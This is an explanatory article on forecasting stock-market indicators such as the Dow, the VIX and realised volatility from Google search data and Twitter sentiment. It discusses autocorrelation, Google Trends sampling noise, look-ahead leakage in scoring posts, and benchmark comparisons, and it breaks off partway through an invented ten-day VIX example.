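# Forecasting stock-market indicators from web searches and Twitter sentiment: what the evidence shows and where the gains are fragile

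## What is being forecast, and why searches and tweets might help

Since about 2010, economists and computer scientists have tried to forecast the stock market from what people search for on Google and post on Twitter (now X). They usually start with a model that forecasts a market series from its own past, add a series built from searches or posts, and check whether the errors get smaller. The possible improvement depends heavily on which market series the researcher picks.

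### The targets

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, or Dow, is an index of 30 large US companies. It weights them by share price, so a 1% rise in a $400 stock moves it four times as far as a 1% rise in a $100 stock. The Dow tracks the market well despite this odd weighting. *A Century of Market Reversals* (Bogousslavsky, LeBaron and Pontiff, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between its daily return and that of a broad US index from 1933 to 2022.

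Suppose the Dow closes at 40,000 on Monday and 40,400 on Tuesday. Tuesday's level is 40,400 and the direction is up. The log return, which is the change in the natural logarithm of the price, is ln(40,400) − ln(40,000) = 0.00995, or 0.995%, slightly below the ordinary percentage change of 1%. Log returns are convenient because the daily ones in a week sum to the weekly one.

Trading volume is the number of shares that change hands. Turnover is volume divided by the number of shares outstanding, so if investors trade 400 million of 100 billion shares, turnover is 0.4%. Volume has grown for decades, so Bogousslavsky and colleagues subtract a running average of past volume from the logarithm of turnover to see whether a day was busy by recent standards.

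Realised volatility measures how much prices moved within a period, in either direction. For a day, it is the square root of the sum of the squared log returns over short intervals. Four intervals with returns of +0.5%, −0.5%, +0.5% and −0.5% leave the price where it started, so the day's return is zero, but the realised volatility is 1%. Multiplying by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives the annualised figure usually quoted, here about 16%. *Can internet search queries help to predict stock market volatility?* (Dimpfl and Jank, 2011) uses ten-minute intervals. On 10 October 2008, during the financial crisis, its figure for the Dow passed 150% annualised, which is more than 9% in one day. Searches for the index that day rose to over eleven times their average.

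The VIX is the forward-looking counterpart, a constant 30-day measure of expected volatility. Cboe calculates it from the weighted prices of S&P 500 options with between 23 and 37 days left to run, according to its *VIX fact sheet*. A VIX of 20 corresponds to annualised volatility of 20%, or about 1.3% a day and 5.7% over the 30 days. Between January 2007 and February 2018 it ranged from 9.14 to 80.86, according to *Is VIX still the investor fear gauge?* (Neffelli and Resta, 2018). Although the VIX covers the S&P 500, most researchers in this field use it alongside the Dow because the S&P 500 and the Dow move together closely enough.

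### Some of these series remember yesterday

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. A high value today makes a high value tomorrow very likely if the autocorrelation is close to 1, but today's value is almost no help in predicting tomorrow's if it is near 0.

The table below gives one-day autocorrelations. The S&P 500 and VIX figures come from Neffelli and Resta. The rest come from *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (Halousková and Lyócsa, 2025), which followed 404 large US stocks from 2010 to 2021, along with Google searches and tweets that contained general stock-market terms. The last column is the square of the autocorrelation, the share of a series' variation that a linear forecast from the previous day's value can account for.

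| Series | One-day autocorrelation | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily return | −0.10 | 1% |
| VIX | 0.98 | 96% |
| Realised variance (log, average of 404 stocks) | 0.72 | 52% |
| Google searches (log) | 0.83 | 69% |
| Number of tweets (log) | 0.92 | 85% |
| Positive tone of tweets (log) | 0.39 | 15% |

Volatility's autocorrelation also fades slowly. Halousková and Lyócsa find that it is still 0.38 after 22 trading days, whereas the 0.72 would have fallen to about 0.0007 if it had shrunk by the same proportion every day. Trading volume is similarly persistent. In *Equity Trading Volume and Volatility*, Bollerslev and Jubinski (1999) found that, for companies in the S&P 100, shocks to volume and to volatility both fade very gradually, in most cases at rates too close to tell apart. They attribute this to a single flow of news that drives both.

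The same split appears within the trading day. In *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023) analyzed one-minute returns of the 30 Dow stocks over 103 trading days in 2018 and 2019. At lags beyond about eight minutes, they could hardly distinguish the autocorrelation of returns from random noise. The autocorrelation of the size of returns, ignoring sign, stayed above the noise for more than a hundred minutes in most of the stocks.

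Returns are harder to predict than volatility because traders act on any return they can predict. If they could tell from today's return that the Dow would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the rise would happen today. Predictable volatility doesn't disappear this way, because someone who expects a turbulent day tomorrow does not know whether to buy or sell the index. They can buy options, but that raises option prices, and therefore the VIX, without reducing the turbulence.

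The −0.10 for returns is small, but it implies a gain of about 0.1% the day after a 1% fall, which a forecaster might hope to exploit. Bogousslavsky and colleagues read such reversals as payment to the dealers who buy when everyone else wants to sell, and they find stronger reversals when those dealers can expect high volatility. On that reading, the 0.1% is payment for holding stocks at a bad time. It is also small next to the Dow's daily volatility, which they put at about 0.65%. They put the Dow's average daily return at 0.047%, roughly a fourteenth of that volatility.

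Accuracy in forecasting the level of the Dow can be misleading, because the index usually changes little from one day to the next. Each day's trading starts close to where the last one ended, so a forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's typically misses by only around half a percent. On a chart, such forecasts track the real index closely, even though all of their accuracy comes from the previous day's price.

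### The autoregressive model, and testing on new data

An autoregressive model puts this memory to use. It forecasts a series Y from a constant and its own last n values:

Y(t) = a + b₁Y(t−1) + … + bₙY(t−n) + error

With a single lag, b₁ is roughly the one-day autocorrelation. If the VIX averages 20, b₁ is 0.98 and today's value is 30, the model forecasts 20 + 0.98 × 10 = 29.8 for tomorrow, a slow drift back towards the average. To test online data, Mao, Counts and Bollen (2011), in *Predicting Financial Markets*, fit this equation and then a second version that adds the last n values of a search or Twitter series. If the second version forecasts better, the online series added predictive information that the market's own history did not provide.

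"Forecasts better" can refer to an in-sample or an out-of-sample comparison. An in-sample comparison uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Adding a variable can never make a least-squares fit worse on those data, and even a column of random numbers will nearly always improve it a little. An out-of-sample comparison fits the model on earlier data and judges it on later data. Mao and colleagues had 196 weeks of search data and kept the last 20 for out-of-sample testing. Halousková and Lyócsa fit their models on 1,000 trading days, forecast the next day, move the window forward and repeat, which gives them about 1,260 forecasts for most stocks.

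A model that fits the VIX well in one period can fail in another. Neffelli and Resta find four breaks in the VIX's average level between 2007 and 2018. It averaged about 33 from September 2008 to June 2010, and about 12 from May 2016 to February 2018. A one-lag model fitted only to the first of these periods, with an average of 33 and an autocorrelation of 0.97, would forecast 12.6 on a day when the VIX is at 12. If the VIX stayed at 12, the model would keep forecasting a rise of about 0.6 points every day.

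Choosing search terms is also a form of fitting. Halousková and Lyócsa point out that studies of searches during a crisis are inherently in-sample, since nobody before 2020 would have picked "face masks" as a term relevant to share prices. This is partly why they study scheduled economic announcements.

### Attention and sentiment

Online data can measure attention and sentiment. Attention is how much people search for or post about something, whatever they feel about it. Sentiment is how positive or negative, bullish or bearish, the posts are. Mao and colleagues measure sentiment on Twitter by dividing the number of tweets that contain the word "bullish" by the number that contain either "bullish" or "bearish". A day with 30 bullish and 20 bearish tweets scores 0.6, and so does a day with 3,000 and 2,000, although attention is 100 times as high on the second day.

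The number of Google searches for "Dow" measures how much attention people are paying, but not whether they are frightened or greedy. Some researchers instead count searches for words that suggest a mood, such as "recession", assuming that people who search for them are worried.

Going by the table, attention is persistent, like volatility, and sentiment is much less so. It is therefore reasonable to expect attention to forecast the size of market moves better than their direction. But two persistent series that rise in the same crises will correlate strongly even if the online one adds no information beyond yesterday's volatility.

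### Reasons to expect a lead

People have to notice an investment before they buy it, and many look it up first. Search volume measures this demand for information, while a count of news articles measures only the supply, because it doesn't show who read them. The people searching are mostly small investors. Dimpfl and Jank note that professionals follow the index all day on their own systems. The public is mainly interested in the Dow. Between 2006 and 2011, Americans searched Google for "Dow" about ten times as often as "S&P 500".

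The standard argument for why small investors' attention could move prices comes from Barber and Odean (2008). Investors choose what to sell from the few stocks they already own, but they choose what to buy from thousands and tend to pick whatever has caught their eye. A burst of attention therefore brings in more buyers than sellers and pushes the price up for a while. *Google search volume index and investor attention in stock market*, a review of 56 studies by Ayala, Gonzálvez-Gallego and Arteaga-Sánchez (2024), describes the best-known test. Da, Engelberg and Gao (2011) found that US stocks with a jump in searches rose over the following two weeks, but the gains later reversed.

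It is doubtful how much of this carries over to the Dow. The argument depends on people choosing one stock out of thousands, and a person who searches for "Dow" is not doing that. They may have heard that the market fell, as it did in October 2008. The review also cites two studies in which the link between searches and returns was stronger for smaller firms, and the Dow contains only very large firms. The review's evidence on returns is mixed overall. Several studies report a positive relationship, but Bijl and colleagues (2016) found a negative one in data from 2008 to 2013, and no profit from trading on it after costs.

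Searches could help forecast volatility through a separate mechanism, even if searchers disagree about whether prices will rise or fall. A shock makes prices swing, the swings attract small investors, and their trading adds to the swings. Dimpfl and Jank take this feedback from earlier simulation models of the market. It implies that searches follow volatility and also precede more of it.

Behavioural economists hold that emotion affects how people judge risk, so a cheerful or anxious public might also push prices up or down without any news about companies. The 2010 study that linked the mood of Twitter posts to the direction of the Dow was based on this idea.

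The efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already incorporate the available information, casts doubt on using searches and tweets to forecast returns. Its strictest form includes private information, but the version limited to public information is enough to raise the problem, because anyone can read tweets or download Google's search statistics. If they helped predict tomorrow's return, traders would act on them until the advantage disappeared. The hypothesis does not rule out forecasts of volatility or volume. Volatility can be persistent even if prices are right at every moment.

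The accounts differ in what they predict about timing and about what happens afterwards:

- **Efficient markets:** searches and posts move at the same time as prices or after them, because people react to the news of a rise or fall. Any lead over returns is too small to pay for the trading.
- **Attention pressure:** searches come first, prices rise for some days or weeks, and then they fall back.
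- **Mood:** prices follow the mood in either direction and return once it passes.
- **Slow-spreading information:** posts contain real news that the market has yet to absorb. Prices follow, and the move lasts.

A study that stops at the next day's return cannot distinguish between the last three. The key evidence is whether the return later reverses. Reversal also matters in practice, because a trader who holds on too long loses the gain.

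### Forerunners

Researchers had tested these ideas on older kinds of text. Antweiler and Frank (2004), in *Is All That Talk Just Noise?*, classified about 1.5 million messages from internet stock boards as buy, sell or hold. The messages helped predict volatility, and disagreement among them was associated with heavier trading. The messages' effect on returns was statistically detectable but too small to be worth much. Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, measured the pessimism of a daily *Wall Street Journal* market column by counting words. After unusually pessimistic columns, the Dow tended to fall the next day and then recover, a pattern more consistent with investor mood than with new information.

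Search data had their first successes outside finance. Ettredge and colleagues (2005) related web searches to US unemployment. Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) estimated weekly flu activity from Google queries, and Choi and Varian (2012) did the same for car sales, travel and consumer confidence. These studies estimated current values, which is useful because official figures for flu or car sales come out with a delay, while people look up symptoms or car models straight away. Anyone can see the Dow's current value within seconds, so searches must predict where the market will go to be useful there, which is much harder.

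## Turning searches and tweets into a series without using later information

A model that adds searches or tweets to the market's own history needs them as a series, with one number for each day or week. Each number should use only information available at the time. Researchers often include later information without noticing, which usually makes the forecast look more accurate than it is.

### What Google Trends returns

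Google publishes a search volume index for a term instead of the number of searches. To calculate it, Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for the term by the total for that place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest is 100. Suppose "Dow" accounts for 200 of 1 million sampled searches on Monday, 300 of 1.2 million on Tuesday and 500 of 1 million on Wednesday. The shares are 0.020%, 0.025% and 0.050%, so the index is 40, 50 and 100. Searches for "Dow" rose by half from Monday to Tuesday, but the index rose by only a quarter because total searches also rose.

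The scores depend on the window. If the researcher extends it to include a day with a share of 0.25%, the same three days score 8, 10 and 20. *Basics of Google Trends*, a Google News Initiative lesson for journalists, has readers change the time range and see the score of 100 move to another date.

Rescaling loses information only because Google rounds the scores to whole numbers. Searches for the Dow peaked in October 2008 at over eleven times their average. If that peak is scored as 100, an average day scores about 9, and searches can vary by roughly 11% without changing the score. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014), in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, point out that every new maximum makes the scale coarser. Until 2012 Google returned decimals with margins of error, and the figures for the same term varied within those margins between downloads. Rounding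 now hides the smaller variations.

Google also returns 0 when too few people searched, so a zero may stand for a small number, and it has no logarithm. The search term "Dow" also counts searches for the chemicals company of that name. Google offers "topics" as an alternative, which group related searches, misspellings and translations, but Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial for psychologists, note that Google does not reveal which searches go into a topic.

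### Why two downloads of the same history differ

Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, explain that Google's servers store the answer to a request for up to a day and draw a new sample of searches after midnight UTC. Two identical requests on Tuesday therefore return the same numbers, but repeating the request on Wednesday returns slightly different ones for the whole history.

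Sampling noise in Google Trends is worst for rare terms. If the sample contains k searches for a term, the random error is roughly 1/√k of the value, which is 10% for 100 searches and 1% for 10,000. Nobody outside Google can calculate this error because the company does not disclose the sample's size. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, emailed to ask about the sampling and got no reply. They reviewed 360 social-science studies and found that the large majority never considered whether another download would give the same data.

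*The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021), which studies repeated downloads from the US and Brazil, reports a correlation between two samples as low as 0.496, even for a fairly popular economic topic. If both downloads contain the same true series plus independent noise of equal size, their correlation is the share of each download's variation that is real. About half is then noise, and a simple regression on one download would find only about half of the true effect. Averaging five downloads raises the real share to about 83%, but collecting them takes five days, and a forecaster who needs today's value has only one download of it. A model fitted on averaged history and then fed single downloads will give the new values too much weight.

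More recent evidence is more reassuring. Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *SignalAudit-QD*, downloaded monthly US search histories for 20 AI-related terms in April 2026 and again in August. Of the 2,400 values for 2014 to 2023, 59.6% were identical, and the average gap was 0.69 points. Forecasting that next month's value would equal this month's gave an average error of 2.95 points, so the change between downloads was nearly a quarter of the error that a better model would have to reduce. Their main result held with both downloads, as adding data on AI patents barely changed the average error, by 0.0012 points with the April download and 0.0014 with the August one.

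Google also changed how it collects search data or assigns searches to places in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and values from January 2022 onwards are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Djorno and colleagues saw the number of zeros in their data rise by 40% at the start of 2024. Raw search data made their forecasts of US flu hospitalisations worse than using no search data. After they grouped related terms, smoothed them and removed trends, the same data improved national forecasts by 58%. They were working with hundreds of sparse, flu-related terms, and a term as popular as "Dow" should need less cleaning.

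### Joining daily pieces

Google gives daily values only for fairly short windows, and weekly or monthly values for longer ones. A researcher who wants ten years of daily data therefore has to download pieces and join them. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) joins 250-day pieces into a series of 1,919 days.

Each piece is scaled to its own maximum of 100, so laying them end to end creates jumps that don't reflect changes in searches. Researchers usually fix this by overlapping the windows. If the shared days average 60 in the old piece and 40 in the new one, they multiply the whole new piece by 1.5. Rounding and sampling noise distort this ratio, so averaging over many shared days is safer than using a single day. The errors also accumulate. If each join is off by a random 3%, the scale after eight joins is typically off by about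 8%.

It is best to scale each new piece to the old ones, so that values already in the series don't change. Daily log changes avoid most of the trouble because they don't depend on the window's maximum. For example, a rise from 40 to 50 and a rise from 8 to 10 both have a log change of 0.223. This works only within a piece, so each change across a join should be calculated from the overlap.

### Three ways to score the same posts

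Suppose the day's posts are the five invented ones below, which are deliberately awkward.

| Post | "Bullish" or "bearish" | Word list | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish on the Dow into year-end | bullish | 0 | +0.8 |
| Bearish. This rally is a gift to sellers | bearish | +1 | −0.8 |
| Great, down another 800 points. I love this market | not counted | +0.33 | −0.6 |
| Greedy bears will get crushed. Not selling | not counted | −1 | +0.8 |
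| Bullish! Win big with our free picks | bullish | +1 | irrelevant |
| Score for the day | 0.67 | +0.27 | +0.05 |

The first method is Mao and colleagues' bullish share. Two of the three posts it counts are bullish, so the score is 0.67, where 0.5 is neutral. The method is easy to check and leaves very little to adjust, but it skips most posts and counted the advertisement.

A word list covers more posts. In this example, the positive words are "great", "love", "gift" and "win", and the negative ones are "greedy", "crushed" and "down". Each post scores (P − N)/(P + N), where P and N are its numbers of positive and negative words, and a post with neither scores 0. The day's score is the average of its posts' scores. *Shy of the Character Limit* (Lachanski and Pav, 2017) used this formula with lists of calm and anxious words. In the example, the sarcastic post and the defiant one get scores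 with the wrong sign, and a bearish remark about a "gift" is scored as positive.

Most tweets also contain no words from a short list. In Lachanski and Pav's collection of 10.7 million tweets that expressed some feeling, the most common number of matches per tweet was zero. When they scored the same tweets again with a standard software package and the same kind of list, the two daily series had a correlation of only 0.61. Outsiders cannot make this comparison when the list is private, as it was in the 2010 Twitter mood study.

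The last column shows how a careful reader might score each post, from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). A language model won't always match these scores. Kilian and Kleffmann (2026), in *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for four numbers per Reddit entry: emotional tone, bullishness, sarcasm and relevance to the stock. They separated tone from bullishness because a user can be furious with short sellers and still plan to hold the shares. In the example, the relevance score removes the advertisement. The remaining four posts are close to balanced, whereas the other two methods scored the day as positive.

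### Do better labels give better market signals?

Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), in *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, used five tools to score 70,500 X posts about companies that shareholders had sued. One person also labelled 400 of the posts by hand. The researchers compared the tools' scores with each stock's abnormal return, the part of its return that the market's movement does not explain.

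The table covers the 3,890 company-days on which every tool gave a nonzero score. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Higher scores mean more negative posts, so a useful tool's scores should correlate negatively with returns.

| Tool | Kappa | Correlation with same-day return | Correlation with next-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
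| Claude Haiku (language model) | 0.74 | −0.070 | −0.044 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa (smaller model trained on tweets) | 0.45 | −0.072 | −0.056 |
| Loughran–McDonald (financial word list) | 0.21 | −0.041 | −0.034 |
| VADER (social-media word list) | 0.17 | −0.029 | −0.017 |
| FinBERT (smaller model trained on financial news) | 0.08 | −0.039 | −0.030 |

Claude Haiku was far better than the other tools at classifying the sentiment of the posts, but its next-day correlation was no better than Twitter-RoBERTa's. Tools that agreed more with people tended to have stronger correlations, but five tools are too few to rule out chance. This pattern nearly disappeared when the researchers reduced every score to negative, neutral or positive. Even the strongest next-day correlation, −0.056, corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation in the ranking of returns.

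The tools partly pick up news. Posts from news accounts had a correlation of −0.26 with returns, compared with −0.08 for ordinary investors' posts. The sentiment scores were also related to earlier returns, as expected if people post about falls that have already happened.

Kilian and Kleffmann found much the same with 623,360 Reddit posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia from November 2020 to May 2022. They measured how well each sentiment score separated days before a rise from days before a fall, where guessing would give 0.5. VADER's results ranged from 0.48 to 0.57, depending on the stock and the weighting. The language model's ranged from 0.46 to 0.53.

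For AMC, an index that combined the model's four numbers with Reddit votes accounted for 8.3% of the variation in next-day returns, and high readings came before falls. But this was the only clear result among 15 regressions, and Kilian and Kleffmann did not adjust their tests for the number they ran or for the changing volatility of meme stocks. Language models are clearly better at labelling posts, but the evidence so far is that this does little to improve forecasts of returns.

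### Closing times, weekends and spam

Suppose a company in the Dow reports bad results at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, an hour after the New York Stock Exchange closes. Angry posts follow within minutes, and the shares open lower on Wednesday. If a researcher files those posts under Tuesday and forecasts the return from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close, the posts will seem to have predicted the fall, even though people wrote them in response to the same news after the forecast period had begun.

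Kilian and Kleffmann grouped posts by calendar date, without cutting them off at the market close or converting time zones. They warn that their next-day results are therefore not true forecasts. Converting to UTC does not fix the timing problem, because midnight UTC is 7 or 8 p.m. in New York. The day should run from one close to the next, with a short margin to collect and score the posts. Researchers cannot cut off a daily Google value at 4 p.m., so the cautious choice is to wait a day and use Monday's searches for the return that starts at Tuesday's close.

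Even that may be optimistic in live use. Google provides a separate real-time sample for the last seven days, and the long historical sample ends up to 72 hours before the request. A model fitted on the historical sample therefore has to use either the real-time sample or data that are several days old.

People also post and search on days when the market is shut. Lachanski and Pav tried dropping weekend values, giving Friday the highest value from Friday to Sunday, and giving Friday the lowest. The choice changed which lags of mood looked statistically significant. If Friday scores 0.2, Saturday −0.1 and Sunday −0.4, then Friday's value is 0.2 under the first two treatments and −0.4 under the third. That −0.4 comes from Sunday, so nobody could have used it to trade at Friday's close. Moving weekend posts forward to Monday preserves the order of events, but Monday's value then covers three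 days, so a count of posts has to be divided by three.

Spam distorts counts more than sentiment scores. Aravinthakshan and colleagues classed 17.6% of their posts as spam, and another 12,901 came from law firms looking for clients. Counting these posts as a measure of attention mistakes them for public interest. In their data, the number of posts had a correlation of only −0.03 with the same day's return, and most of the sentiment scores had stronger correlations. Removing irrelevant posts changed the same-day sentiment correlations by at most 0.016. Search data have the same problem, since Google leaves some automated searches in Trends so that spammers cannot tell which of them it has detected.

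Spam filters can also let later information into the series. If a researcher deletes every account that ever sent spam, an account that started sending spam in 2023 disappears from the 2021 data too. The filter for each date should use only what accounts had posted by that date.

### How a window with future days creates a false link

Mood scores have no natural unit, so researchers often standardise them by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Some calculate both from a window with the same number of days before and after the day being scored. The 2010 Twitter study described such a window for its mood series. Lachanski and Pav show why such a window produces a link between mood and the next day's return even if mood predicts nothing.

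Let R(t) be the change in the Dow on day t, independent from day to day and with a variance of 1. Let mood simply respond to the same day's market, plus noise:

X(t) = βR(t) + e(t)

where e(t) has variance σ². Today's mood then has no correlation at all with tomorrow's change. Now subtract the average over nine days, four on each side of t:

C(t) = X(t) − [X(t−4) + … + X(t+4)]/9

The bracket includes tomorrow's mood, X(t+1), which contains βR(t+1). So C(t) contains −βR(t+1)/9, and its covariance with tomorrow's change is −β/9.

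To turn this into a correlation, we need the variance of C(t). Today's mood enters with a weight of 8/9 and each of the eight other days with −1/9. The squared weights add up to 64/81 + 8/81 = 8/9, so the variance is (8/9)(β² + σ²). The correlation is therefore

−(β/9) / √[(8/9)(β² + σ²)]

With equal signal and noise, β = σ = 1, this is −0.111/1.333, or about −0.08.

A rise on any of the next four days lifts that day's mood, which raises the nine-day average and lowers today's score, so low scores come before rises. This false link always has the opposite sign to the true same-day link, and it shrinks as the window widens, to about −0.03 with ten days on each side.

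Dividing by the window's standard deviation does not remove the correlation. Lachanski and Pav simulated a million days for each of many settings and found correlations close to those given by the formula, though somewhat nearer zero when mood responded weakly to the market.

A correlation of −0.08 is small, but it is larger in magnitude than every next-day correlation in the table of five scoring tools. With about 550 trading days of data, it would also pass the usual 5% significance test, so a study could report it as a discovery.

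Computing the average and standard deviation from only day t and earlier days removes the false link. Tetlock and colleagues (2008) standardized their news scores with the previous year's mean and standard deviation, which also works.

Other kinds of processing also leak later information. Djorno and colleagues criticise studies that smooth the whole search series at once, which makes each smoothed value depend on later ones. Rescaling a whole sample to run from 0 to 1 before splitting it into earlier and later parts has the same problem, as does Google's 0–100 scale, which sets the peak to 100. If values never exceed 10 in 2007, the first year of a series, a peak at least ten times as high must come later. Rescaling has little effect on a linear regression, because it only changes the units, but it does affect a rule such as "sell when the index passes 20".

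### Data and models from after the forecast date

Official economic figures change after publication, but usually only the recent ones. Google Trends values routinely change at all dates, as *A Dynamic Linear Model to Forecast Hotel Registrations in Puerto Rico* (2015) points out. Search data for March 2020 downloaded today are therefore today's estimates, which nobody had in March 2020. Rafe and colleagues downloaded their data in 2026, so they call their forecasts for 2020 to 2023 reconstructions. According to Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed, Google updated Trends only every few months before 6 August 2008, so a trader could not have followed a weekly signal from it then. Choosing search terms with hindsight also brings later information into the series.

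Some tweets disappear over time. Lachanski and Pav bought tweets from 2007 and 2008 some years later and estimated that about 10% of those in the original study were missing. If people tend to delete embarrassing predictions, the remaining tweets will appear more accurate than the full set was.

Scoring old posts with a language model is a newer way to leak later information into a series. The training data of a model trained in 2025 include accounts of the GameStop surge of January 2021, so the model may rate "this is going to explode" in a post from that month as more bullish than it would without them. Kilian and Kleffmann used a 2025 model to rate posts from 2020 to 2022. Their instructions also told it that "diamond hands" and similar slang are bullish, which people learned during the episode itself.

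If contamination matters, the language model's advantage over simple word lists should be larger on posts from before the end of its training data than on later posts. Aravinthakshan and colleagues tested this by comparing cases from 2002 to 2021 with cases from 2024 and 2025. In the daily data, the model's advantage in correlation was only 0.009 larger in the older cases, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to +0.046. This is reassuring but inconclusive, because the upper end of the interval is as large as the next-day signals themselves. When they used one observation per lawsuit, the advantage was larger in the older cases, as contamination would predict, but there were only 127 lawsuits.

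The surest way to keep later information out of the scores is to score only posts written after the model's training data end, but this leaves a short test period. He and colleagues (2025) propose training models only on text from before each forecast date. Removing company names helps with single stocks, but less with the Dow, because the model can still tell when a post about the collapse of Lehman Brothers was written.

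### Getting the data in late 2026

The Google Trends website is free, and its data go back to 2004. Many researchers automate it with the packages pytrends and gtrendsR, which Google does not support, as Moon and Barlev point out. Google also has an older programming interface (API), sometimes called Google Extended Trends for Health. Researchers must describe their project when they apply for access, and the terms forbid them to share the data.

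Google (2025) announced a more general Trends API in July of that year. In August 2026 it was still an early test version, open only by application. Google says it gives priority to applicants who have a definite use, can start soon and will provide feedback. The API provides daily, weekly, monthly or yearly data for a rolling window of 1,800 days, and Search Engine Journal reports that the data run to two days before the request.

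Its main advantage is that Google scales the values consistently, so results from separate requests can be combined without the overlapping windows. The drawback for market research is that the history is short. In December 2026 the window starts around the beginning of 2022, so it excludes both the 2008 crisis and the crash of March 2020.

Posts from X, formerly Twitter, are harder to obtain. When the 2010 mood study appeared, Twitter gave free access to all public tweets, but the company ended free research access in 2023. Aravinthakshan and colleagues collected their posts through X's API and, to comply with its developer terms, published only the posts' ID numbers, their own labels, and a script that fetches the text again. Anyone who repeats their study needs their own API access and will miss any posts that users have since deleted.

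A new study can best avoid using later information by collecting both series live and storing every download with its date and time. Neither the Trends website nor X will later supply the data as they stood when they were downloaded.

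## Scoring the forecast: benchmark, error and direction

Once a search or Twitter series has one properly dated number for each day, a forecaster can test whether it adds anything to the market's own history. The result depends on the benchmark, the days in the test and the measure of error. Changing only the measure can reverse which of two sets of forecasts ranks higher.

### The benchmark and the extended model

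Most studies take the autoregressive model as the benchmark and compare it with an extended model, which forecasts a market series Y from its own last n values and the last n values of an online series X, such as the search volume index for "Dow":

Y(t) = a + b₁Y(t−1) + … + bₙY(t−n) + c₁X(t−1) + … + cₙX(t−n) + error

Statisticians call these models nested because the extended model becomes the benchmark if every c is zero. Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, used both models with the daily change in the Dow as Y and a mood score as X.

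The Granger causality test compares the two models in-sample. Its null hypothesis is that every c is zero. If S₀ is the benchmark's sum of squared errors, S₁ the extended model's, and T the number of observations, the test statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/n] / [S₁/(T − 2n − 1)]

The Granger test's F statistic is large when the error falls by more than n useless variables would usually achieve. With 193 usable weeks and three lags, three useless variables cut the squared error by about 1.6% on average, and a cut of about 4.1% is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 days, a cut of 0.8% is significant. A long sample can therefore produce a highly significant Granger test even when the forecasting gain is too small to notice.

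Passing the test doesn't show that searches move the market. Mao and colleagues give the example of cloud cover, which may help to predict rain without causing it. The relationship between searches and the market often passes the test in both directions, as expected if volatility attracts searchers whose trading adds to it. The result also depends on what else is in the model. Searches might improve a forecast of realised volatility that uses only its own past, but add nothing once the model includes the freely available VIX.

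The no-change forecast is a simpler benchmark that needs no fitting. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that if a series is a random walk, meaning each change is pure chance, no forecast can beat the no-change forecast except by luck. The Dow is close enough to a random walk that every forecast of its level needs this comparison. Many studies leave it out. According to *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025), machine-learning papers on volatile economic and financial series mostly compare complex models with one another.

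The no-change forecast can also beat an autoregressive model where that model should have an advantage. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, forecast the volatility of 11 large US stocks, with and without measures of the tone and number of *New York Times* articles. Their benchmark used volatility and trading volume over the previous day, week and month. The no-change forecast's average loss was lower than the benchmark's by 2% one day ahead, 5% a week ahead and 33% a month ahead.

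The 33% came almost entirely from three stocks. The first version of the benchmark had only 337 days of data, and for Johnson & Johnson its coefficients on past volatility summed to 0.61, compared with about 0.98 in later versions with more data. The no-change forecast in effect fixes this sum at 1, which avoids the estimation error. Lis and colleagues also measured volatility over a trailing year, so their target barely moved from day to day, which favours the no-change forecast. The autoregressive model should do better with a more variable target. Reporting both benchmarks is safest.

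### Testing on later days

The simplest out-of-sample test has a fixed origin. The forecaster fits both models once, on data up to a certain date, and forecasts the days after it. Bollen and colleagues fitted their models on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested them on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December, so the errors may reflect conditions peculiar to those three weeks.

In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster moves the origin forward after each forecast, as Halousková and Lyócsa did. The training data can grow or keep the same length:

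- **Expanding window:** the model uses everything up to the forecast date. This gives the most data, but data from 2008 still influence a forecast for 2017.
- **Rolling window:** the model uses only the most recent stretch, such as 1,000 days, and drops the oldest day as it adds a new one. It adapts faster after a break in the series, but its coefficients are noisier.

The VIX's average level has breaks, so a gain that appears with only one kind of window is suspect. Lis and colleagues used both kinds, including a 252-day rolling window, and refitted the models at five dates.

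Forecasts of more than one day ahead need a gap between the training data and the test period. Suppose the target is average volatility over the next 22 trading days and the forecaster fits the model at the close on 30 June. The target for a training example from 20 June runs into July, so it includes outcomes not yet known on 30 June. Lis and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the last days of training data before each test period, as many days as the forecast horizon.

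Choosing the lags and window length is part of fitting the model, as is choosing the search terms. A researcher who switches from three lags to five after looking at the test errors has used the test days for training.

### Ten days of the VIX

The invented example below compares two sets of forecasts for the VIX, which starts at 20. The benchmark is an autoregressive model with one lag, 4.1 + 0.8 × yesterday's VIX. It forecasts that the VIX will move one-fifth of the way back to an average of 20.5 each day, a rate exaggerated to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The extended model also uses web search data. The last column shows which model correctly forecast the direction of the day's change.

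| Day | Previous VIX | Actual VIX | Benchmark | Extended model | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 20.1 | 19.8 | benchmark |
| 2 | 21 | 20 | 20.9 | 20.7 | both |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 20.1 | 21.0 | both |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 21.7 | 23.9 | extended |
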